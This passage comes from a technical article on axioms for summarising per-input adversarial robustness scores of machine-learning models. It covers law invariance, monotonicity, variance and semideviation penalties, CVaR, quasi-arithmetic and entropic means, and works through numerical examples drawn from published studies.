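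The evidence that these measures help in training comes from ordinary classification losses, not distances to adversarial examples. Williamson and Menon trained classifiers on synthetic data and on census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute, over 100 random splits of each dataset. As they put more emphasis on the worse-off group, the gap between the groups narrowed but accuracy fell. Dentcheva and Tian report more optimistic results, with high accuracy at the same or better levels of fairness.

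### Looking only at the worst group

Worst-group evaluation reports the lowest group average, so it violates law invariance by design. It needs no group weights and satisfies the other four axioms, but its result depends only on the worst group. If Model D's average on photographs without pedestrians dropped from 4.0 to 2.0, its worst-group score would stay at 2.0.

On a finite test set, a coherent measure is the worst average over some set of weightings of the inputs. Shen and colleagues show that the measure is law-invariant exactly when the complete set contains every reordering of each weighting in it. Worst-group evaluation of models C and D uses two weightings, one spread evenly over the 100 pedestrian photographs and the other over the remaining 900. Making this measure law-invariant requires adding all the reorderings, which include an even weighting of any 100 photographs. The worst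 average over those weightings is the CVaR at 10%.

This CVaR is 2.0 for both models. For D, it equals the average distance on pedestrians. For C, it is the average over 100 photographs that may have nothing in common except that the model does badly on half of them, and C's average distance on pedestrians is 3.8. The caution makes sense when nobody knows which groups matter, but it discards useful information when the test set records who is a pedestrian. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) interprets CVaR as the worst average loss over subgroups of a given size, but computes it separately for each group when labels are available, in an experiment that ranks nursery applications from families in different financial positions.

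### Which distribution?

So far each test photograph has had the same probability, 1/1,000. Law invariance is always relative to a distribution, and changing the distribution can break a tie. Suppose a city taxi company uses the two models, and 30% of its cameras' photographs show pedestrians. Model C is still fragile on 5% of inputs, but D is fragile on 15%. A measure that is law-invariant relative to the city's distribution can therefore give the two models different numbers, so part of the complaint about C and D is about the choice of test set.

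But nobody knows the city's distribution exactly. Shen and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis banks used questionable probabilities for mortgage defaults and underestimated their losses. A law-invariant measure based on those probabilities would underestimate the losses too. They propose *partial law invariance*, which keeps the axiom only for losses whose distribution the analyst trusts. An insurer with decades of property claims can judge them by their distribution alone, but it has no good reason to treat a newly listed stock as equally risky just because a model assigns it the same distribution. The taxi company may know from trip records how much of its driving is on motorways, but not how often a pedestrian steps out at night. It can reasonably apply law invariance to scores that depend only on the type of road.

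Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, trace this kind of doubt to an objection Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. In their version of his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Going by distributions alone, someone whose best guess is 30 blue balls should be indifferent between a bet on red and the same bet on blue, but many people prefer red because they know the odds.

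A natural response is to evaluate a model under several candidate distributions. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, distinguish three forms of law invariance:

- *Loss law invariance*: under any one candidate distribution, two models with the same spread of scores get the same number.
- *Scenario law invariance*: if one model has the same spread of scores under two candidate distributions, it gets the same number under both.
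- *Strong law invariance*: the same spread of scores always gets the same number, whichever model and candidate distribution produced it.

They prove that loss and scenario law invariance together imply the strong version under a mild technical condition. They consider loss law invariance always desirable but have doubts about scenario law invariance, since a risk manager may find the same distribution of losses harder to accept in a recession than in a boom. The equivalent for a car might be an icy road, where a model could have the same distances as on a dry road but its mistakes matter more because the car takes longer to stop.

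Fadina and colleagues also show that the overall risk must equal the highest risk under any candidate if three conditions hold: a constant loss is always assigned its own value, adding a candidate never lowers the assessed risk, and a loss that is no riskier than another under every candidate is no riskier overall. The second condition is debatable, as they acknowledge, because a reassuring new scenario might be a good reason to lower the assessment.

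Taking the worst case over a range of group mixes separates models C and D without severity factors. Suppose pedestrians could appear in 5% to 30% of photographs, with the mix within each group unchanged. Model C's mean stays at 3.8, while D's falls from 3.9 to 3.4 as the share of pedestrians rises, so the worst cases are 3.8 and 3.4. If the share can be anything from 0% to 100%, D's worst case is 2.0, the same as in worst-group evaluation. Worst-group evaluation can therefore be seen as taking the mean, which is law-invariant for any fixed mix of groups, and finding its lowest value across all possible mixes.

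Averaging a tail measure over the candidate populations can go badly wrong, although it looks less pessimistic. Suppose a model is equally likely to face a population with no fragile inputs or one in which 20% of inputs have distance 0. All other inputs in both populations have distance 4. The model's CVaR at the 10% level is 4 in the first population and 0 in the second, which average to 2. Now suppose the engineer knows that 10% of inputs have distance 0. The overall chance of a fragile input is the same, but the CVaR is 0, so being unsure about the population raises the score from 0 to 2.

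Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove in general that averaging CVaR over candidate distributions rewards greater uncertainty about which one is right. They propose turning the analyst's beliefs into a set of plausible distributions, larger for a more cautious analyst, and taking the worst case over that set. Under suitable conditions, the set shrinks as data accumulate, so a larger test set leads to a less pessimistic score. This makes the approach more attractive than using a fixed set of candidates.

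The reference distribution matters even less when an attacker chooses the inputs. The distance score allows for an attacker who perturbs a given photograph, but the test set still determines how often each photograph appears. If attackers can submit any photograph, they will pick one with distance 0, and both C and D have plenty. The only sensible summary is then the worst case, which is law-invariant and ties the two models at 0. If attackers can only choose when to attack among scenes with pedestrians, 5 of the 100 photographs are fragile for model C and 50 for model D. Frequencies in the whole test set are a poor guide to either attack, because the outcome depends on which inputs the attacker can reach.

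## Must a model that is better on every input get a better number?

Under monotonicity, a model that scores at least as high as another on every input can't get a lower number. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, call the property "self-explanatory", and hardly anyone disputes it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves it for two metrics, including the share of inputs on which no small change to the text alters the model's decision. Maloyan treats the proof as a check on the definitions, because a metric that could fall when a defence gets stronger on every input would be useless for comparing defences.

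Yet several published measures break the axiom. This is a side effect of formulas designed for sensible purposes, such as penalising erratic behaviour or describing how bad the failures are.

Monotonicity alone rarely settles how to rank two real networks, because one rarely beats the other on every input. Combined with law invariance, it settles more cases. Suppose two models are scored on a test set with equal weights, and the first model's scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as high as the second's at every position. The first model's scores can then be reordered to be at least as high as the second's on every input. Reordering doesn't change Φ, so every law-invariant, monotone measure must rank the first model at least as high. The axioms leave the ranking open only when the sorted lists cross, as they do for models A and B. A's lowest distance is 0 against B's 3, but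 its highest is 8 against B's 4.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

A common measure rewards consistency by subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the mean score, where λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that scores 0 on every input has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so it gets 0. Suppose a second model scores 1 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so with λ = 1 it gets −0.2. The second model gets the lower number even though it is never worse than the first and sometimes better.

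A smaller λ only moves the problem. If a share p of inputs score 1 and the rest score 0, the result is

p − λ√(p(1 − p)),

which is negative whenever p is below λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.1, that still happens when fewer than about 1% of inputs score 1. On a test set of N equally weighted inputs, the largest λ that never breaks monotonicity is 1/√(N − 1). For 10,000 inputs this is 0.01, too small for the penalty to have much effect.

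Under this formula, a vendor could also raise a model's number by making the model worse. The second model's number would rise from −0.2 to 0 if its vendor ruined its performance on the one input in ten that it handles well. Philosophers who write about equality call this levelling down.

Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean can fail in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, repeat an example from earlier work by Maccheroni and others. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. With λ = 1, the first gets 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 and the second gets 2.75 − 2.19 = 0.56. If the payoffs are read as robustness scores on individual inputs, improving the most robust quarter of the inputs cuts the overall number by more than half.

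It is easy to work out when this happens. Take an input with probability p and score r, and raise its score by a small amount δ. The mean rises by pδ and the variance by about 2pδ(r − mean), so the number changes by about

pδ(1 − 2λ(r − mean)).

This is negative as soon as r exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). The variance penalty is therefore safe if no score can be that far above the mean, but whether that holds depends on the unit. In the one-in-ten example with λ = 1, the number is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, just above the 0 of the model that always fails. If the unit is half as large, the score of 1 becomes 2 and the number becomes 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16.

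### A variance penalty for language models

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, use a variance penalty to measure what they call ethical robustness. They start with an ordinary request, such as advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly, and have another language model add pressure, for instance a five-minute deadline and a close friend on one side. The conversation continues for several rounds with new pressures. Each response y gets a score m(y), and the overall robustness is

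E[m(y)] − 0.5 × Var[m(y)].

To apply monotonicity, we need to know whether a higher m is better or worse, and the paper is unclear about this. The score m is the sum of four components, each scaled from 0 to 1: toxic wording, unsafe advice, refusal and visible reasoning. The first two rise with bad behaviour, while the paper treats the other two as signs of good behaviour. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the sum as a "combined ethical risk signal" but interpret a higher final result as more robust. Taken literally, this means a more toxic response can make the model look more robust. If m is a risk, the variance penalty also has the wrong sign, because subtracting it makes an erratic model look less risky.

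The same paper defines a robustness index on which higher values mean greater robustness. The index is 1 minus a weighted sum of the scores for unsafe advice and toxic wording, plus the refusal score, with any negative result replaced by 0. It can reach 2. Applying the variance formula to this index tests the paper's idea more fairly.

With λ = 0.5, raising one response's score can lower the number only if the new score is more than 1 above the mean. That can't happen if all scores lie between 0 and 1, so the formula is monotone on that scale. It is not monotone if scores can go up to 2. Suppose nine responses in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 1. The mean minus half the variance is then 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055. Improving the tenth response to 2 lowers the result to 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02.

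The penalty probably did little harm to the published results, because it is so small. Jamshidi and colleagues report robustness scores with these means and standard deviations:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.444 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, stays within about 0.02 of the mean and ranks the models in the same order. This falls short of the paper's aim of having large fluctuations reduce the score meaningfully. The order is also uncertain, because another table in the paper puts GPT-4o first, with a mean robustness of 0.93 after stress, and LLaMA-3-8B last, with 0.54.

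### Averaging only the failures

Adversarial severity, the average distance among the failures, breaks monotonicity even though it has no penalty for spread. Suppose the threshold ε is 1 and a model has distances of 0.2 and 0.8 on two inputs. Both count as failures, so the severity is 0.5. If the second distance improves to 1.2, that input no longer counts as a failure, and the average drops to 0.2. The model is better on one input and equal on the other, but its severity is worse because the average no longer includes the milder failure. If the first input also improved past the threshold, there would be no failures to average and the severity would be undefined.

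Adversarial frequency has no such flaw, because raising a distance can take an input out of the failures but never add one.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the frequency of failures improved while their severity got worse. They further trained LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on adversarial examples found by their own algorithm. With a threshold of 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03% after two rounds. The average distance among the failures also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7, which is a worse severity by their definition. We can't tell from the published figures whether every image improved, so this isn't a proven violation, but we would expect this pattern if the mildest failures had crossed the threshold.

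Multiplying the frequency by the gap between the threshold and the severity removes the problem:

frequency × (ε − severity).

This is the average shortfall below ε, counting inputs above ε as zero. It never increases when distances rise, so its negative is a monotone robustness measure. For LeNet it improved from 0.0715 × 7.6 = 0.54 pixels to 0.0503 × 8.3 = 0.42. In the two-input example it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

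Leaving out misclassified inputs, as Bosman and colleagues do, causes the same problem. Without the misclassified input, model A's mean is about 4.4. Suppose further training makes the model classify that input correctly, but with a distance of only 0.5. The input now counts, and the mean falls to 4.05. Scoring misclassified inputs as 0 avoids this problem because the mean then rises from 4.0 to 4.05.

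### Is predictability worth breaking the axiom?

There are serious reasons to care about spread. Jamshidi and colleagues argue that models with similar averages can differ greatly in how often they fail badly, and that rare, severe failures often dominate the risk of using a model. Holland and Tanabe (2021) argue more broadly, in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, that the mean is only one property of a loss distribution, favoured partly out of habit and convenience. They list the variance and the interquartile range among the alternatives, and also allow a criterion that requires performance to stay within a band around a target, so that a model can fail it by doing too well.

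Predictability is useful. If a driverless car hands control to a person when sensor noise gets too strong, its engineers need to know what level of noise is too strong. A network that tolerates noise of 3 on every image lets them set a single cut-off. If an improved network tolerates 3 on some images and 10 on the others, the cut-off at 3 still works, and the engineers can ignore the extra robustness if they have no use for it. A wish for predictability can therefore justify preferring model B to model A, whose higher mean comes with some very fragile inputs, but it can't justify marking a model down for becoming more robust on some inputs and no less robust on the rest.

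Holland and Tanabe also recall an example by the statistician Leo Breiman, in which one classifier has uniformly higher margins than another but need not do better on new data. The example shows that individual scores may be poor evidence of how a model will perform later. No way of combining the scores can fix that, so the example doesn't count against monotonicity.

### Penalties that respect monotonicity

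The standard deviation treats an unusually high score as being just as undesirable as an unusually low one. The *semideviation* counts only the low side. In its simplest form, it is the average amount by which scores fall short of the mean, with scores above the mean counted as zero shortfall. The corresponding robustness measure is

Φ(R) = E[R] − c × E[max(E[R] − R, 0)],

where c is the weight on the penalty. Ogryczak and Ruszczynski, in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models*, studied semideviations as an alternative to the variance. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) gives the condition for a whole family of such measures: they are convex and monotone if c lies between 0 and 1.

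To see why c can be at most 1, suppose no score falls and the mean rises by d. Each input's shortfall can grow by at most d, because its own score hasn't fallen. The average shortfall therefore grows by at most d, and the penalty by at most c × d. If c is at most 1, the penalty grows by no more than the mean does, so the model's number can't fall. With c = 2, the model that scores 1 on one input in ten gets 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, which is lower than the 0 given to a model that scores 0 on every input.

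| Measure | From 0 everywhere to 1 on one input in ten | From 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean − standard deviation | 0 → −0.2 | 1.38 → 1.27 |
| Mean − variance | 0 → 0.01 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| Mean − semideviation | 0 → 0.01 | 2.00 → 2.13 |

Subtracting the semideviation from the mean still favors consistent models. With c = 1, model A gets 4 − 1 = 3 and model B gets 3.5 − 0.25 = 3.25, so B ranks higher despite its lower mean. *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015) confirms that combining the mean with the semideviation gives a law-invariant coherent risk measure, while combining the mean with the standard deviation gives a measure that lacks monotonicity.

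Han and colleagues work out which other penalties keep monotonicity. They consider convex measures of spread that don't change when every score rises by the same amount and that double when the scores double. Translated to robustness scores, subtracting such a penalty from the mean keeps monotonicity exactly when the penalty never exceeds the gap between the mean and the lowest score. This limit is necessary because a model is at least as good on every input as a steady model that always gets the first model's lowest score. The steady model has no spread, so its number is that lowest score, and a penalty larger than the gap would push the first model's number below it. In the one-in-ten example, the standard deviation is 0.3, which exceeds the gap of 0.1.

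The difference between the mean and the CVaR passes this test. Subtracting a fraction c of it from the mean gives (1 − c) times the mean plus c times the CVaR, which may be easier to explain to a buyer than a semideviation. Han and colleagues also allow curved penalties, provided the penalty never grows faster than the safe measure of spread. For example, a penalty can ignore spread up to some tolerance.

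Maccheroni and others proposed a repair that keeps the variance but caps high scores before applying the formula. In the investment example the cap is 2.5, so both lists become 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and both get 1.625. The improvement from 4 to 5 no longer lowers the number, but it doesn't raise it either. Wang, Chen and colleagues object to the tie because any sensible person would always choose the second investment. Their version gives every outcome a minimum weight. If that weight is one half, raising the payoff from 4 to 5 in a quarter of cases adds at least 0.125.

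Strict monotonicity is a stronger requirement than the axiom, and for distances it is often too strong. The worst case, the quantile and CVaR all stay the same under some improvements. Bastani and colleagues deliberately disregard distances above their threshold, because they only care about changes too small to alter a person's judgement. If a perturbation is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a network should not score better for still reading the image as a 3. It is defensible for a measure to stay the same after such a gain, but not for it to get worse.

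### Using monotonicity when distances are uncertain

The axiom earns its keep when exact distances are out of reach. If L is a verifier's lower bound on each input's distance and U is an attack's upper bound, a monotone Φ guarantees that

Φ(L) ≤ Φ(R) ≤ Φ(U).

Suppose the distances for three inputs have lower bounds of 1, 2 and 3, and upper bounds of 2, 2 and 6. The true mean then lies between 2 and 3.33, the worst case between 1 and 2, and the mean minus the semideviation between 1.67 and 2.44. These ranges hold wherever each distance falls between its bounds. Their width depends partly on translation equivariance. They cover only the test set and don't include the uncertainty from sampling the inputs.

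If a measure isn't monotone, computing it from the lower and upper bounds on each input's distance may not give bounds on its true value. For example, suppose severity has a threshold of 1, one distance is known to be 0.2, and a second is between 0.8 and 1.2. The lower bounds give a severity of 0.5, and the upper bounds give 0.2 because 1.2 is over the threshold and is left out. If the second distance is 0.98, the true severity is 0.59, which is outside that range. With the mean minus the standard deviation, lower bounds of 0 on every input give 0, while upper bounds of 1 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest give −0.2.

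In Bastani and colleagues' results for the original LeNet, an older attack gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32% and their own gave 7.15%. Since attacks never understate a distance, the true frequency on those images is at least 7.15%, and a stronger attack can only raise the estimate. The same two attacks gave severities of 11.9 and 12.4, but the true severity could be higher or lower than either. When several attacks are available, the best upper bound for each input is the smallest distance that any of them found.

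Upper bounds alone can still rank two models wrongly. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LeNet on examples from the older attack and another on examples from their own. After two rounds, the frequencies measured with the older attack were 0.99% and 1.12%, so the first copy looked slightly more robust, but only because it had learned to resist that attack. With the stronger attack, the frequencies were 6.97% and 5.03%, and the second copy looked clearly more robust. To be sure that one model is more robust than another on the test set, its lower bound on robustness, from verification, has to be above the other's upper bound, from attacks.

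## What do normalisation and translation equivariance fix about the scale?

An engineer who learns that a model's overall robustness lies between 2 and 3 will want to know the unit. Normalisation and translation equivariance together settle this. Start from a score of zero on every input and add a constant c:

Φ(c) = Φ(0 + c) = Φ(0) + c = c.

A network that tolerates a perturbation of 3 on every image therefore gets an overall score of 3, in the same unit as the individual distances. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls this property idempotency. It lets people interpret any score by comparing the model with one that has the same distance on every input. Model B from the ten-input example has a CVaR of 3 at the 20% level, so by that measure it is as robust as a network with a distance of 3 on every input. Robust accuracy doesn't allow this comparison, because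 at a budget of 3, a network with a distance of 3 everywhere and one with a distance of 300 everywhere both get 100%.

Normalisation contributes little by itself. Without it, translation equivariance gives Φ(c) = Φ(0) + c, so the number for every evenly robust model is off by Φ(0). Subtracting Φ(0) from every model's number corrects this without changing any ranking.

Adding monotonicity keeps the overall number between the lowest individual score, m, and the highest, M:

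m = Φ(m) ≤ Φ(R) ≤ Φ(M) = M.

Marichal reasonably considers a result outside this range unnatural. The two scale axioms alone don't prevent such a result. The mean minus the standard deviation satisfies both, yet it gave −0.2 to a model whose lowest score was 0.

### How far errors in the distances can move the number

Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, apply financial risk measures to the losses that a model makes in training. They point out a useful consequence of monotonicity and translation equivariance, which carries over to robustness scores. Suppose every estimated distance R̂ is within δ of the true distance R. Then R is at most R̂ + δ on every input, so

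Φ(R) ≤ Φ(R̂ + δ) = Φ(R̂) + δ.

Exchanging R and R̂ gives the same inequality in the other direction. The overall number is therefore wrong by at most δ, the largest error in any individual distance.

Suppose a verifier tests perturbation sizes 0.002 apart, on a grid like the one Bosman and colleagues used, and settles every case. Each distance is then accurate to within 0.002, and so are the mean, the quantile and the CVaR. If the verifier times out on some images, the errors in the distances for those images can be much larger.

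The bound also extends the earlier argument about a badly calibrated camera to a camera that alters each image differently. If no image changes by more than 0.5, model B's CVaR of 3 can't fall below 2.5. This seems the best practical argument for translation equivariance, because it turns a limit on how much each image changes into a guarantee about the whole population.

A single bad estimate makes the bound very loose. In the earlier example of three inputs, the distances had lower bounds of 1, 2 and 3 and upper bounds of 2, 2 and 6. The largest gap is 3, but the mean can vary by only 1.33. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) has a sharper bound, which holds for coherent measures:

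|ρ(L₁) − ρ(L₂)| ≤ ρ(|L₁ − L₂|).

The bound follows because L₁ is at most L₂ + |L₁ − L₂|, and by subadditivity the risk of that sum is at most the sum of the two risks. For the mean, the bound is the average error, 1.33 in the example. For CVaR at the 10% level, it is the average of the largest 10% of errors. If one distance in 1,000 is off by 3 and the rest are exact, the CVaR is off by at most 0.03, while the worst case can be off by 3.

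Both bounds still hold if translation equivariance is weakened to require only that adding a positive c to every score raises the overall number by *at most* c. In finance, this weaker axiom is called cash-subadditivity. Laeven and Rosazza Gianin (2022), in *Quasi-Logconvex Measures of Risk*, recount that researchers accepted translation equivariance for about a decade before El Karoui and Ravanelli argued for the weaker version on the grounds that interest rates are uncertain. The weaker axiom is enough for someone who wants only the error bound, but it also allows the mean of capped distances, which ignores improvements above the cap.

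### Scores between 0 and 1

Translation equivariance can't be applied directly to survival probabilities, because a shift can move them outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if an image survives random noise with probability 0.97, adding 0.05 gives 1.02. We could restrict the axiom to shifts that keep every score between 0 and 1, but it would then rule out very little, because no nonzero shift is possible once one input scores 0 and another scores 1.

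For 0/1 scores, translation equivariance only constrains the shift between failing everywhere and surviving everywhere. The square of robust accuracy satisfies this restricted axiom and is also law-invariant, monotone and normalised, although it turns 70% into 49%. It has a sensible meaning as the chance that two inputs drawn independently at random both survive. These four axioms are therefore not enough to justify reporting plain robust accuracy instead of its square.

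Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, fix the scale differently. They study models that turn an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. Each image gets a score for how much its embedding varies under ordinary edits such as compression or blurring, with higher scores meaning *less* robustness. They require five properties of the individual score:

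- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It never falls when the set of allowed edits grows.
- It is 0 if no edit changes the embedding.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some set of edited versions cancel out, so that they sum to zero.
- It stays the same if all the embeddings rotate together.

Two of the three candidate scores fail the fourth property. One is based on the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings, and the other on the largest straight-line distance. For three embeddings spread evenly around a circle, the cosine score is 0.75. The third candidate, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, gives 1 for the same three embeddings and satisfies all five properties.

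Normalisation and translation equivariance fix both ends of the scale but not the spacing in between. The spacing matters because Liu and colleagues average the scores over images. They prove that the straight-line score is the square root of the cosine score, call the two equivalent and leave out the straight-line results. However, the equivalence holds only for single images, not for averages. Suppose one model has cosine scores of 0 and 0.64 on two images, and another has 0.25 on both. The averages are 0.32 and 0.25, so the second model looks more robust because its average is lower. Taking square roots gives 0 and 0.8 for the first model and 0.5 on both images for the second. The averages are then 0.4 and 0.5, so the first model looks more robust.

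Liu and colleagues found the same overall patterns with the cosine score as with the ball radius, so the problem may not have affected their conclusions. A quantile would avoid the problem, because taking square roots doesn't change the order of the scores. Marichal recommends using only medians and other order statistics when only the order of the scores has meaning.

### Distances and their unit

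Marichal distinguishes two kinds of numerical scale on which differences have meaning. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, both the zero and the unit are conventions. On a *ratio scale*, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is a convention. A summary of temperatures should therefore respect changes of both zero and unit, but a summary of lengths only has to respect a change of unit.

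Distances to adversarial examples are on a ratio scale, since a distance of 0 means that the model is already wrong or on the verge of being wrong. The overall measure should therefore be positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every distance by a positive constant multiplies the measure by the same constant. Measurement theory gives no reason to also require translation equivariance, so that requirement needs a physical argument, like the one about the faulty camera.

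Positive homogeneity and translation equivariance are independent properties. The mean, the worst case, the quantile and CVaR have both, while the geometric mean is positively homogeneous but not translation equivariant. Suppose one network has distances of 1 and 9 on two images, and another has 3.5 on both. Their geometric means are 3 and 3.5. If every distance rises by 5, the geometric means become 9.17 and 8.5, which reverses the ranking of the two networks.

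Laeven and Rosazza Gianin explain how translation equivariance is related to positive homogeneity. Applying any translation equivariant measure to the logarithms of the scores and exponentiating the result gives a positively homogeneous measure. For example, doubling every score adds log 2 to every logarithm, which doubles the final number. This procedure turns the ordinary mean into the geometric mean, which suits someone who thinks that an improvement from 1 to 2 is worth as much as one from 4 to 8.

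The geometric mean is a poor choice for distances because they can be 0. Model A has one misclassified input with a distance of 0, so its geometric mean is 0, whatever the other nine distances are. If that distance were 0.01 instead, the geometric mean would be 2.09. A measurement error of 0.01 can therefore change the geometric mean by more than 2, while the bound on errors limits the change in any monotone, translation equivariant measure to 0.01.

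Some comparisons divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right before any perturbation, so as not to count ordinary mistakes twice. This ratio is neither translation equivariant nor monotone. At a budget of 3, model A's ratio is 70%/90%, or about 78%. Adding 1 to every distance changes it to 80%/100%, a rise of 2 percentage points that has no connection to the 1 unit of distance. If instead the misclassified input becomes correct with a distance of 0.5, the ratio falls from 78% to 70%.

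Some measures that fail translation equivariance are easy to repair. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, describes a general method, which leads from the average shortfall below a threshold to CVaR. With a fixed threshold, the average shortfall is not translation equivariant, because inputs stop contributing once they pass the threshold. The repair lets the threshold r move and takes the highest value of

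r − (1/α) × E[max(r − R, 0)].

For model A with α = 20%, a threshold of 1 gives 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a threshold of 3 gives 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0. The highest value is 0.5, which is A's CVaR. If every distance rises by 1, the best threshold and the CVaR also rise by 1.

### Transform, average and transform back

The geometric mean belongs to a large family. Choose a continuous, strictly increasing function u, apply it to every score, take the average, and then undo the transformation:

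Φ(R) = u⁻¹(E[u(R)]).

Mathematicians call this a *quasi-arithmetic mean*, and economists call it a certainty equivalent. If u(x) = x, it is the ordinary mean, and if u(x) = log x, it is the geometric mean. Every quasi-arithmetic mean is law-invariant and monotone and satisfies Φ(c) = c, so among the axioms discussed so far, only translation equivariance restricts u.

It narrows the choice drastically. Translation equivariance means that the shifted function u(x + c) has to produce the same mean as u(x). Two functions produce the same mean only if one is a multiple of the other plus a constant, so

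u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c)

for some numbers a(c) and b(c). If u is smooth with a positive slope, differentiating with respect to x gives u′(x + c) = a(c)u′(x), and setting x = 0 gives a(c) = u′(c)/u′(0). Therefore

u′(x + c) × u′(0) = u′(x) × u′(c).

The derivative of u turns sums into products, and the only continuous functions that do this are constants and exponentials. So u is linear or exponential, apart from a constant multiple and an added constant, neither of which affects the mean. This result dates from around 1930. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) credits Nagumo with establishing the special properties of the exponential mean, and Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* credits de Finetti with the version for risk measures. Pasteczka's *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) proves the result without assuming that u is smooth.

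The choice of measure is no wider if we give up meaningful units and require only that adding the same constant to both models' scores never changes which one ranks higher. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that rankings by the mean and by the average exponential meet this weaker requirement. No other function in the quasi-arithmetic family does, because an unchanged ranking leads to the same equation for u.

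Pasteczka also proves that, for positive scores, power means are the only positively homogeneous quasi-arithmetic means. A power mean averages a fixed power of each score and then undoes the power, with the geometric mean as a limiting case. Of these, only the ordinary mean is also translation equivariant. CVaR has both properties, which is possible because it is not a quasi-arithmetic mean.

One reason to want a quasi-arithmetic mean is that it can be calculated in stages. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) prove in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that, under some technical conditions, a normalised, strictly monotone, law-invariant measure gives the same result in stages as all at once if and only if it is a quasi-arithmetic mean. Their stages are points in time, but they could also be categories of photographs. A laboratory would apply the measure within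 each category, replace each score with its category's result, and then apply the measure again.

CVaR fails this test. Suppose one category has distances of 0 and 2, and another has 4 and 6. At the 50% level, the CVaR of all four distances is 1. If we work in stages and first replace each distance with its category's CVaR, we get 0, 0, 4 and 4, whose CVaR is 0. This difference matters if laboratories publish only a summary for each category, but hardly at all if they publish every distance.

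### The exponential mean

With low scores weighted more heavily than high ones, the exponential case is the entropic measure from earlier, now with an adjustable constant γ:

Φ(R) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)],

where γ > 0 sets how strongly the measure emphasises fragile inputs. (A negative γ would emphasise the most robust inputs and violate the convexity axiom.) Setting γ = 1 gives the earlier results of 1.83 for model A and 3.38 for model B.

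With γ = 1, model A's ten exponentials add up to about 1.60, of which the misclassified input contributes 1. Raising that input's distance by a small δ therefore raises A's entropic measure by about 0.62δ, whereas the ordinary mean would rise by only 0.1δ. The entropic measure is less abrupt than the worst case because every input affects it, but a few very fragile inputs can still dominate it.

Translation equivariance holds because adding c to every distance multiplies every exponential by exp(−γc). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −γ turns this factor into an added c.

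Multiplication doesn't work so neatly, which is why the earlier change of unit reversed the ranking of models A and B. Write Φ_γ for the measure with parameter γ. Then, for any positive k,

Φ_γ(kR) = k × Φ_kγ(R).

Changing the unit of distance has the same effect on the ranking as changing γ. Because γ has units of one over distance, a published value of γ can't be interpreted without the unit of the distances. According to Föllmer and Knispel, the measure approaches the mean as γ shrinks to zero and the worst case as γ grows.

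| γ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (the mean) | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 3.07 |
| Growing without limit (the worst case) | 0 | 3 |

Model B overtakes model A at a γ of about 0.18. CVaR also has a parameter that can reverse the ranking, but that parameter is a share of the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the unit and is much easier to explain. A buyer can say that the worst 5% of images matter most, but it is hard to see how they would choose a γ of 0.18 per pixel level.

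### Fragility relative to a target

Other researchers have built axiom systems for robustness that leave out translation equivariance altogether. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, consider a manager who acts on a forecast, such as a grocer ordering stock, and has a target for the cost. They measure how quickly the cost overruns the target as the forecast gets worse. Let v(d) be the actual cost minus the target when demand turns out to be d, and let s(d) be the size of the forecast error, on a scale that the analyst chooses. The *fragility* of the decision is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

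v(d) ≤ k × s(d) for every possible d.

Suppose the grocer's target is 100. The cost is 95 if the forecast is exact, 120 if it is off by 10 units, and 130 if it is off by 20. The overruns are 20 and 30, or 2 and 1.5 per unit of error, so the fragility is 2.

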